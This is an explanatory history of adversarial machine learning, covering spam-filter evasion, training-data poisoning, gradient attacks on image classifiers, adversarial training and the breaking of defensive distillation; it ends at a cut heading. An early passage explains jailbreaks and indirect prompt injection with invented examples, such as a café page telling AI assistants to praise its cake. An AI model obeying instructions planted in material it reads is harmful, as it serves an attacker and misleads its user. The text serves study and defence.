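# Adversarial machine learning as a research field: from attacks on classifiers to attacks on generative AI

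## What adversarial machine learning is and where it came from

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning systems fail under deliberate attack and how to build systems that withstand it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. Under this definition, rewording a spam message until a filter passes it is adversarial machine learning, while stealing the password to the server that runs the filter is ordinary cybercrime.

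### Basic terms

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" and "legitimate". Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. To train one, a programmer collects examples with known labels and picks a loss, a formula that turns the model's errors on those examples into a single number (higher is worse). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the loss. To decide how to adjust them, it usually uses a gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast a result would rise or fall after a small change to each number it depends on.

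An attacker can use the same calculus by holding the parameters fixed and taking the gradient of the score with respect to the input. The gradient shows which parts of an email or a picture to change, and in which direction, to move the score most.

A system's security can be judged only against a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field's first decade and more, lists three kinds of goal: integrity violations, in which a malicious input gets through while the system otherwise works normally; availability violations, which make the system useless to legitimate users; and privacy violations. A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, while a black-box attacker has access only to its outputs. White-box access is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to test the worst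 case. Biggio and Roli doubt that a pure black-box attacker exists, since anyone who attacks an image classifier knows that it reads pixels and can guess what sort of pictures it was trained on. The task often limits what the attacker can change, since a virus, for example, must still run after it has been disguised.

The three main families of attack are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker deliberately alters an input so that a model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers often study bounded perturbations, which are changes kept below a fixed size, usually measured by an ℓp norm. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, ℓ2 is the straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the size of the largest single change. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data to change what the trained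 model does. A backdoor attack is a type of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears in an input. Privacy attacks use a model's outputs to learn about the model or its data, for instance whether one person's record was in the training set. Training-data extraction is a privacy attack that recovers pieces of the data themselves.

Generative models, which produce text, images or other content, brought further kinds of attack. Large language models (LLMs) generate text, and an agent is an LLM that reads outside material and acts through tools such as email, a browser or code. Vassilev and colleagues keep the same three attacker goals for these systems and add a fourth, misuse, which means getting the model to do something its owner has restricted.

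A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user. For example, a developer might train a film chatbot never to give away endings. A user then asks it to play an usher gossiping after the show, and the chatbot gives away the ending in that role.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model reads so that the model serves the attacker instead of its user or developer. Suppose a café owner hides a line on the café's web page telling AI assistants to call its carrot cake the best in town. A user asks an assistant to summarise the page, and the summary misleads the user by praising the cake. This injection is indirect because the instruction arrived through a third party's page. Vassilev and colleagues attribute the weakness to LLMs receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and they compare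 it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in database software. They use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include a user's own text that overrides the developer's instructions. Users and engineers were reporting prompt injection attacks by 2022.

The field also has terms for defences and for testing them. Adversarial training means training a model on attacks made against it. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit changes the output. A system-level defence sits in the software around a model and limits what the model can do if an attack on it succeeds. Red teaming is an organised attempt to make a system fail before others do. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it is meant to defeat. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or tasks in which the attack reaches its goal. These two shares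 can differ a great deal, so the figure means little unless the reader knows which one it is.

### Spam filters, 2003 to 2006

The early work concerned spam, where real attackers were already active. John Graham-Cumming wrote POPFile, a free program that sorted email with naive Bayes, a method that estimates from word frequencies how likely a message is to be spam. In January 2003, he remarked in his slides *The Spammer's Compendium* (Graham-Cumming, 2003) that spammers seemed to have noticed programs like his and had started to respond.

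A year later he attacked a learned filter himself. According to a BBC article quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time. Whenever a copy got through, he used it to train a second, "evil" filter, which helped him find the best collection of extra words.

The winning words included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", which puzzled people. The programmer Tim Peters, in a message quoted by Becker (2004) in *spam classification breaker*, explained that a filter trained on one person's mail learns its own set of innocent words, which an outsider without access to that mail can deduce only by sending thousands of test messages. Another message in the thread suggested that Graham-Cumming had perhaps been to a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. The same writer described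 a cheaper trick, which he had seen only very rarely, of disguising spam as a reply to something the victim had posted in public. Even that cost much more per victim than sending one email to millions of addresses, so the word attack, though it worked, made little business sense for a spammer.

Researchers soon modelled the contest mathematically. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) argued that data-mining methods wrongly assume that the data do not change in response to the data miner's actions. Spammers and fraudsters change their behaviour to produce false negatives, which are harmful items that the classifier passes. The usual remedy was to keep rebuilding the classifier by hand. Dalvi and colleagues instead treated classification as a game and computed the best classifier to use against an opponent who also plays the best strategy. In their spam experiments,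 it greatly outperformed a classifier trained in the standard way. Biggio and Roli describe the method as repeated retraining on simulated attacks, and see little difference between it and the adversarial training that others later applied to deep networks.

The spammer's moves in such a game are easiest to see with a linear classifier, which gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words present, and labels the message spam if the total is above zero. Biggio (2025), in *Wild Patterns*, a lecture with the same title as the survey, works through a message that begins "Start 2007 with a bang!" and recommends a stock.

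| Word | Weight | Counts in original | Counts in altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | +2 | +2 | 0 (now "St4rt") |
| bang | +1 | +1 | 0 (now "b4ng") |
| portfolio | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| winner | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| year | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| university | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| campus | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | +6 | −1 |

Misspelling two words lowers the score from 6 to 3. Adding "campus", a word typical of a professor's legitimate mail, lowers it to 3 − 4 = −1, and the message passes. A human reader still understands the pitch. The attacker gains most by first changing the words with the largest weights, positive or negative. This suggested a rough defence before 2010, which was to train the filter to spread its weights more evenly so that a spammer has to alter more words.

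All this assumes that the spammer can see the classifier's weights. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and asked how much an attacker must learn about a classifier to defeat it. They measured how far the message he sends, x, departs from his ideal message, xᵃ, with the cost function a(x) = Σ aᵢ|xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|, where aᵢ sets how much each unit of change in feature i counts. They found efficient ways to learn enough about linear classifiers to defeat them, and demonstrated these methods on real spam data. A secret linear filter was therefore not much safer than a published one, at least against an attacker who could query it.

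Marco Barreno and colleagues classified attacks more broadly in their 2006 paper *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* They separated attacks that influence training ("causative") from those that only exploit a trained model ("exploratory"). Biggio and Roli's threat model derives from this scheme.

According to Biggio and Roli, in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. The spammers then added random noise to the images, making them resemble the distorted-letter tests that websites use to block spam bots.

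### Poisoning the training data, 2006 to 2012

If a spam filter keeps learning from incoming mail, outsiders can add to its training data by sending it messages. Poisoning attacks, which tamper with training data, appeared from 2006, first against programs that generate signatures for computer worms. In 2008 Blaine Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a learned filter of the same kind as Graham-Cumming's. According to the abstract, which Mason (2008) forwarded to the SpamBayes mailing list in *interesting paper*, an adversary could make the filter useless with access to only 1% of the training messages. The attack used spam that contained a very large number of different words. After training on it, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and misclassified legitimate mail. Mason added that he had not seen spammers use attacks like this.

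Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used optimisation instead of the hand-made trick to design the attack. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. The attacker looks for the one extra training example that does the most damage. He copies an example from the class he means to harm, gives it the wrong label, and computes how the loss on a separate set of examples would change if he moved the copy slightly. This calculation is difficult because moving the copy also shifts the boundary, and much of the paper derives that shift. He then moves the copy slightly in the direction that raises the loss, retrains the SVM, and repeats until the loss stops rising.

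When a classifier was trained on 100 images to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, adding a single image designed by the attacker raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs shown. Mislabelling a random image did much less harm. The training sets were tiny, and the results varied a good deal between runs. The attacker also knew all the training data, an assumption that Biggio and colleagues called generally unrealistic but defended as a worst case. Their experiment does establish that an attacker can calculate the damage in advance.

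### The nonlinear classifier that seemed safe

By 2013 researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade. Many hoped that nonlinear ones would be harder to evade, because the effect of changing one feature depends on all the others, which leaves no list of weights for an attacker to read off. That year Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and tried to evade it. Their most aggressive attack succeeded for 50% of malicious files against a linear classifier and for 0.025% against a nonlinear SVM, as Biggio quotes them. They admitted that they had no rigorous explanation, but their intuition was that the true features lay "hidden behind" a complex transformation that is mathematically hard to invert.

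That guess was wrong, though reasonable given the two-thousandfold difference. Biggio and Roli point out that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple to fool nonlinear ones. Nobody had yet attacked the nonlinear model with a method designed for it. An attacker also doesn't need to invert the transformation, because the gradient at any input shows which small change moves the score fastest.

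Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013, posted online in 2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned this into a general procedure. Let g(x) be the classifier's score, positive for malicious, and let x⁰ be the malicious file. The attacker looks for

x* = arg min g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much he has changed and d_max is his budget. He computes the gradient of g at the current x, steps downhill, and pulls x back inside the budget if it has strayed outside. He does not stop on just crossing the boundary, because a defender could catch him there by moving the threshold slightly. For a linear classifier the gradient is simply the list of weights, the same everywhere. For a nonlinear one it changes from place to place, so he recomputes it at each step.

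They tried it on 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, with the detector set to wrongly flag 0.5% of benign files. The features were counts of structural keywords. Deleting an object can corrupt a PDF, but adding one is easy, so they allowed the attacker only additions. Five to ten additions almost always got a malicious file past the linear SVM. The nonlinear SVM was somewhat harder to evade, and neural networks at first looked much more robust.

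The reason for that robustness was mundane. Far from its boundary a neural network's score is nearly flat, so the gradient is close to zero and the attack stalls before it starts. Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the objective, which rewards resemblance to known benign files:

F(x) = g(x) − λ·p(x),

where p(x) estimates how common files like x are among benign ones and λ sets how much that counts. With this "mimicry" term the attack found its way downhill again, and far more files evaded the networks. (Against the linear SVM the term was a hindrance, since the direct path already worked.) A failed attack, in other words, had measured the attack's weakness and not the classifier's strength.

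An attacker without a copy of the model could label 100 files of his own by querying it, train a substitute on them, and attack the substitute. The result worked against the original with only slightly less success. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov applied the gradient method to PDF detectors based on nonlinear learning and found them vulnerable after all.

### 2004, 2013 or 2014?

Biggio and Roli hold that the field began in 2004 with work by Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek. They call the belief that it began in 2014 the "primary misconception" about the subject. In that year, a paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew wide attention by showing that deep networks could misread images after changes too small to see. Biggio and Roli do not quote anyone who argues for 2014, but they find the date implied in later papers that treat the security of deep networks as the whole subject.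 As evidence for an earlier start, they can cite a 2007 workshop on learning in adversarial environments and a workshop series on AI and security that held its tenth meeting in 2017.

Vassilev and colleagues also point to 2013, but only for gradient attacks, which they credit Szegedy's group and Biggio's with discovering independently that year. They trace evasion itself to the spam work of 2004 and, earlier still, to a 1988 paper by Michael Kearns and Ming Li. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) opens his reading list on evasion attacks with the gradient paper by Biggio and colleagues, but he is advising newcomers where to start reading and does not date the field.

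Biggio has a stake in this history, and one of his claims is too broad. He and Roli write that the 2013 paper contained the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear learning algorithms, and his 2025 slides label that digit classifier nonlinear. The paper itself describes the classifier as a linear SVM, and its evidence that the attacks work against nonlinear models comes from the PDF files. This doesn't weaken the case for 2004, which rests on other people's work and seems clearly right on the record.

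The choice of date also affects which attacker one has in mind. The spammer of 2004 has something to sell, needs his message to stay readable, and has reason to change it as little as possible. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group had no attacker in mind and looked for the smallest change that would alter a label because they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned.

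## Laboratory attacks on image classifiers, 2013 to 2020

From 2013, research on evasion shifted from spam and PDF files to images. In the experiment that came to dominate this work, researchers changed the pixels of each test image within a fixed limit and counted how many images a trained classifier mislabelled. Most of the images came from three public collections: MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits, 28 pixels square), CIFAR-10 (colour images in ten classes, 32 pixels square) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

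A common limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. A digital picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and under this limit each number may rise or fall by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A light brown pixel with the values (200, 120, 40) can become any colour between (192, 112, 32) and (208, 128, 48), all of them similar browns. The attacker may change every pixel by the full amount.

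### The smallest change that alters a label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture x that would make a deep network give it a wrong label t of their choosing. A label flips all at once, so it has no slope for an optimiser to follow. They therefore replaced the condition "the label is t" with the network's loss for t, which falls smoothly as the network gets closer to that answer, and solved

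minimise c·‖x′ − x‖² + L(x′, t),

keeping every pixel value in its valid range. The first term penalises change and c sets how heavily. A standard optimisation program called L-BFGS solved the problem for one value of c after another, in search of the closest picture that received the label t. Biggio's group had done the reverse with PDF files, fixing the budget and pushing the score as far as it would go.

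Attacks on AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, distorted 64 pictures by an average of 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in pixel value. People could not see the difference. The altered pictures often also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on different pictures.

### Many tiny changes add up

The L-BFGS search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster method by going back to linear classifiers, the kind that spammers had beaten ten years earlier. In symbols, the score of such a classifier is Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of input xᵢ. Suppose the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε. Each product then grows by ε|wᵢ|, so that

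change in score = ε · Σ|wᵢ|.

No single input has moved by more than ε, but the sum has as many terms as the picture has inputs. To put numbers on it, let every weight be +0.01 or −0.01 and let ε be 8/255, or about 0.031. On an MNIST digit, with 784 inputs, the score moves by 0.25. On a colour photograph 299 pixels square, with 268,203 inputs, it moves by 84. If the attacker chose the directions by coin toss instead, most of the changes would cancel out and the photograph's score would typically move by about 0.16. Ordinary camera noise is therefore mostly harmless while a chosen change of the same size is not. (A real model with more inputs would probably have smaller weights, which makes the growth less steep than in this example.)

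Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues guessed that close to any given picture a network behaves linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient in place of the weights. Their fast gradient sign method is

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL),

where L is the loss for the correct label. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The whole attack needs one gradient computation.

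The best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon after a change about as large as the smallest step in an 8-bit image. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a shallow classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 steps and is plainly visible. They defended using such a large change by arguing that the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them easily.

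### Repeating the step

A single step relies on slopes measured at the original picture, and those slopes change along the way. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues took several smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this version closely under its general name, projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))).

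Here xₜ is the picture after t steps. The method resembles the one Biggio's group used on PDF files, but it starts from a random point within the limit and moves every pixel value by the same amount, α, at each step. The projection Π keeps the picture inside the limit. For example, with a limit of 8 and steps of 2, a pixel value that was originally 120 and has reached 130 goes back to 128.

An attack like this can get stuck on a minor peak of the loss and miss a much higher one. To see how often that happens, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. It reached many different peaks, all of nearly the same height. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. They tested only a few networks and did not prove the conjecture.

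### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had returned to Szegedy's problem of the smallest change that produces a chosen label. They wanted to test a defence called defensive distillation, which their attack defeated. For a change δ they minimised

‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max(max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ).

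The Z values are the network's raw scores for each label, before it converts them into probabilities. The function f measures how far the target label t's score is below the highest score among the other labels, and it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until t's score is higher by that margin.

Much of the gain came from this choice of f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which earlier attackers had mostly used, and the best needed about a third as much change to the picture. For one probability-based candidate, the slope at the original picture was about 500,000 times smaller than at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of c worked all the way from one to the other. Flat scores had also stalled the early attack on PDF detectors.

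They then attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, trying to make the classifier assign each one a randomly chosen wrong label. An attack counted as successful if it produced that label, however much it changed the photograph.

| Attack | Average largest change to a pixel value (scale 0 to 1) | Share of photographs given the target label |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.064 | 2% |
| Repeated gradient sign | 0.01 | 99% |
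| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ version | 0.006 | 100% |

Repeating the step accounts for nearly all of the difference in success, though the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a smaller change. When any wrong label counted as success, even the single step succeeded every time, with a change of 0.004, or 1/255 of the pixel range. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a clearer advantage when the size of the change was measured in other ways. The version that changes as few pixels as possible changed an average of 48 to get any wrong label, in photographs of about 89,000 pixels. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this version and the ℓ2 version made far smaller changes than the best earlier attacks.

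### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Szegedy's group had tried adding adversarial examples to the training data, but making them took too long. The fast gradient sign method was quick enough to make this practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to minimize the average of its loss on clean digits and its loss on attacked ones, generating new attacks as the network changed. Its error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error between 86% and 90%, as expected if random changes mostly cancel out.

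Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal down as a single problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the worst allowed change to each picture, while the defender solves the outer minimum by finding parameters for which that change does little harm. The training program runs PGD on each batch of pictures and then updates the network on the results as if they were ordinary training data. If the inner maximum were exact and the remaining loss were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the guarantee depends on the conjecture about peaks.

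This work also showed that networks trained on large single-step changes learned to handle those changes but had no resistance to PGD. The earlier drop to 17.9% had therefore shown resistance to only one weak attack. Training against PGD also required much larger networks, because small ones ended up assigning every picture to the same class.

On MNIST, with a limit of 0.3, the best network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tried. CIFAR-10 was harder.

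| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network, limit 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner objective, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy trained only on clean pictures | 86.0% |

The same network design reached 95.2% on clean pictures after ordinary training, so the defence lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about eight points, and it still failed on more than half of the attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues called the result significant but "still far from satisfactory". They also wrote that secure neural networks were within reach, a claim their MNIST figures supported much better than their CIFAR-10 figures did. They published their code and invited others to attack the networks.

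### Why attacks transfer

The last two rows of the table concern transfer, in which an example made to fool one model also fools another. Biggio's group had relied on transfer when they attacked PDF detectors through a substitute model. A transfer attack is weaker than a direct one. Seven steps of PGD reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 50.0% using the network's own gradients, and to 64.2% using gradients from a copy that had gone through the same adversarial training. Examples made with a copy without that training barely lowered the network's accuracy.

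An adversarial example is more likely to transfer to another network if the attacker aims for a wider margin of misclassification. Carlini and Wagner widened the margin by raising κ, and examples made on an undefended network then transferred to the one protected by distillation. They argued that anyone proposing a defence should have to show that it stops transfer.

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that transfer happens because different networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they took digits that had fooled a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near the patterns it has learned. Among the digits that each simpler model also misclassified, the linear classifier gave the same wrong answer as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3%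 of the time. Both figures are far above chance, since there are nine wrong digits to choose from. The linear classifier's higher agreement fits the theory, though Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that the theory did not explain every shared mistake.

### What causes the weakness

Szegedy's group had suggested that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary pictures, so rare that a test set would almost never contain one. This doesn't explain transfer well, because nothing would make separately trained networks have pockets in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues moved inputs along the gradient of the loss and found wide, continuous regions of error. An average of twelve networks, which should have smoothed out individual quirks, still misclassified 91.1% of attacked digits.

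Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) attributed adversarial examples to a flaw in the model, which they considered too linear. Other researchers blamed the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, or training sets that were too small. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributed them to the data. The paper defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, meaning that it tends to indicate the right class. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use both kinds.

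Suppose the cat pictures in a collection have a faint grain that the dog pictures lack. A network can use the grain to tell cats from dogs, and an attacker can add it to a dog picture without anyone noticing.

To find out whether such patterns exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They slightly altered the pixels of each picture until an ordinary network assigned it to another class they had chosen, and stored it with that class as its label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful.

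| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, each class always moved to the same new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. An alteration that makes a network label a dog "cat" might add a little visible cat shape, and Gabriel Goh showed that this kind of leakage could account for a small part of the result in the random version. The last row is the most convincing because it addresses this objection. Every dog in that version's training set has the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible shape would learn to call dogs cats and do badly on normal pictures, but the network got 43.7% right.

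In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make a new version of each training picture. They started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until the network's last internal layer responded as it had to the original. The new pictures therefore contained mainly the patterns that the robust network used. A new network trained on them in the ordinary way, without attacks, was fairly robust. When they made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that the vulnerability comes only from the model or the training method, since both were ordinary and only the data had changed.

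The theory also explains transfer, since networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

Not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that exploit no useful pattern. They did not transfer to other networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing of value, so at least some adversarial examples are plain bugs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes whether the fragile patterns should be called features. In its experiments, they helped networks trained on labelled pictures but were of little use to models trained without labels. That narrows the claim to training with labels, though this is how the classifiers that researchers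 were attacking had been trained.

### How the bounded perturbation became standard

Goodfellow and colleagues had justified a very small limit by noting that a camera storing 8 bits per value discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not change its answer because of one. This reasoning doesn't justify 8/255, let alone the 0.3 that researchers used on MNIST, but the larger limits had practical advantages. If the change is small enough, the correct label stays the same and nobody has to check thousands of altered pictures by eye. The limit is also easy to state and to enforce inside a gradient attack, and the result is a single percentage that other groups can try to beat.

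Shared code and habit also helped. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes software that includes the fast gradient sign method as a ready-made function. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no norm matches human perception perfectly and that they used the three common ones largely because earlier papers had.

### Physical attacks and the question of realism

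Attacks on printed or solid objects seemed to bring laboratory work closer to real-world conditions. Kurakin's group showed that adversarial examples could still work after being photographed. Mahmood Sharif and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), made patterned glasses frames that let the wearer fool a face recognition system. In work published at a conference in 2018, Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier mistook it for a different sign. These attacks are harder than changing a file, because the pattern has to work in varying light and from different angles and distances. They also mostly abandon the small ℓ∞ limit, since the glasses and stickers are easy to see.

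In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked who would actually carry out such attacks. The group included Ian Goodfellow, who had invented the fast gradient sign method. They found well over fifty papers on defences that followed the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may make only changes with a small norm. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make the altered picture indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a compelling example.

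The real attackers they described have much more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the video or film it off a television screen, because his viewers don't mind. A spammer designs his image from scratch and has no original to stay close to. A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything he likes in front of the camera. These attackers would sometimes benefit from a subtle change, but if it fails they can make a bigger one.

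Gilmer and colleagues were just as sceptical about the stop sign. A vandal who wants cars to miss it can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also blow over in the wind, and some people wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing and false signs anyway. Instead of the glasses, an intruder at a guarded entrance would prefer a disguise that fools the guard as well as the camera. The norms are also a poor measure of how much a change stands out to people. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, yet it counts as a large change under any ℓp norm.

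The usual reply is that resistance to small changes is necessary for security and can be measured. Mądry and colleagues had made a version of this argument a year earlier, calling robustness against well-defined classes of attack a "stepping stone" to fully resistant models. Resistance to small changes is necessary because an attacker with more freedom can still make them, so a network that fails against changes of 8/255 also fails against that attacker. Gilmer and colleagues use the same reasoning when they call it a warning sign if a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one.

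But the reply works only where the attacker can make those small changes. The pirate streaming the boxing match can, because he uploads a file and controls every pixel. The vandal at the crossroads can't adjust each pixel inside a car's camera by 3%, so the car doesn't strictly need resistance at 8/255. Even where that resistance is necessary, it may achieve little, because a pirate who fails at 8/255 will crop the picture instead. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a stop sign classifier that resists tiny changes but reads ordinary signs less well. The CIFAR-10 network had a similar drawback, as its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 95.2% to 87.3%.

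The critics limited their argument to security, where it is convincing, and accepted that there were other reasons to study small changes. A year later, for example, Ilyas and colleagues used bounded perturbations to find out what networks learn from data, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether any criminal would use one.

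## How defences were judged: repeat tests and proofs

A researcher who proposes a defence usually attacks it and reports the accuracy that remains. That figure is only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might lower it. A proof can show that no allowed change to a given input will alter its label, and the share of inputs for which this is proved is a lower bound on robustness.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 test pictures correctly. An attack changes the label of 40, and a proof guarantees that no allowed change can alter the label of another 35. The robust accuracy, the share of pictures the classifier would still label correctly after the worst allowed change, is then between 35% and 60%, because the other 25 pictures are unresolved. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*,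 point out that finding the exact figure is NP-hard in most practical cases, so it is effectively infeasible for large networks. They add that a large gap remains between the upper bound from attacks and the lower bound from proofs.

Most defences came without a proof, so confidence in them depended on how hard someone had tried to break them. At first, the inventors usually did this testing themselves.

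### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that changes only how a network learns. A classifier turns its raw scores z into probabilities with a formula called softmax,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where the "temperature" T is normally 1. A higher T brings the probabilities closer together. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and records the probabilities that it gives each training picture. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same design on these probabilities instead of the plain labels, again at a high temperature, and runs it with T = 1. Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to keep the network from fitting single pictures too tightly,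 so that small changes to a picture would affect its output less.

Defensive distillation appeared to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that it also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, rebuilt the defence for MNIST digits with T = 100, the setting that had been hardest to attack. The attack used in the original tests, which alters a few pixels at a time, produced the chosen wrong label only 0.45% of the time. They traced the attack's failure to the size of the network's raw scores. During training, softmax divides these scores by 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger; their average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. The scores stay that large when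 the defender sets T back to 1.

If an ordinary network gives two labels scores of 5 and 0, softmax gives the second label a probability of 0.7%, and a small change to the picture changes that probability measurably. With scores of 500 and 0, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The arithmetic that neural networks usually use rounds this to zero, and the slope becomes zero too. An attack can avoid the rounding by working from the raw scores, but it can then produce large score changes that barely affect the probabilities.

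Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 before taking the gradient and made two smaller changes to the attack. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which label ranks first. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of digits and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and needed 45 pixels, though this comparison is a little unfair because they had tuned the attack for the distilled network. The stronger attacks that Carlini and Wagner published the next month succeeded every time on both kinds of network. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a variant.

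The distilled network was as easy to fool as any other. It had looked robust only because it lacked the gradient that attackers use. The PDF detectors of 2013 had looked robust for much the same reason.

### Nine defences from one conference

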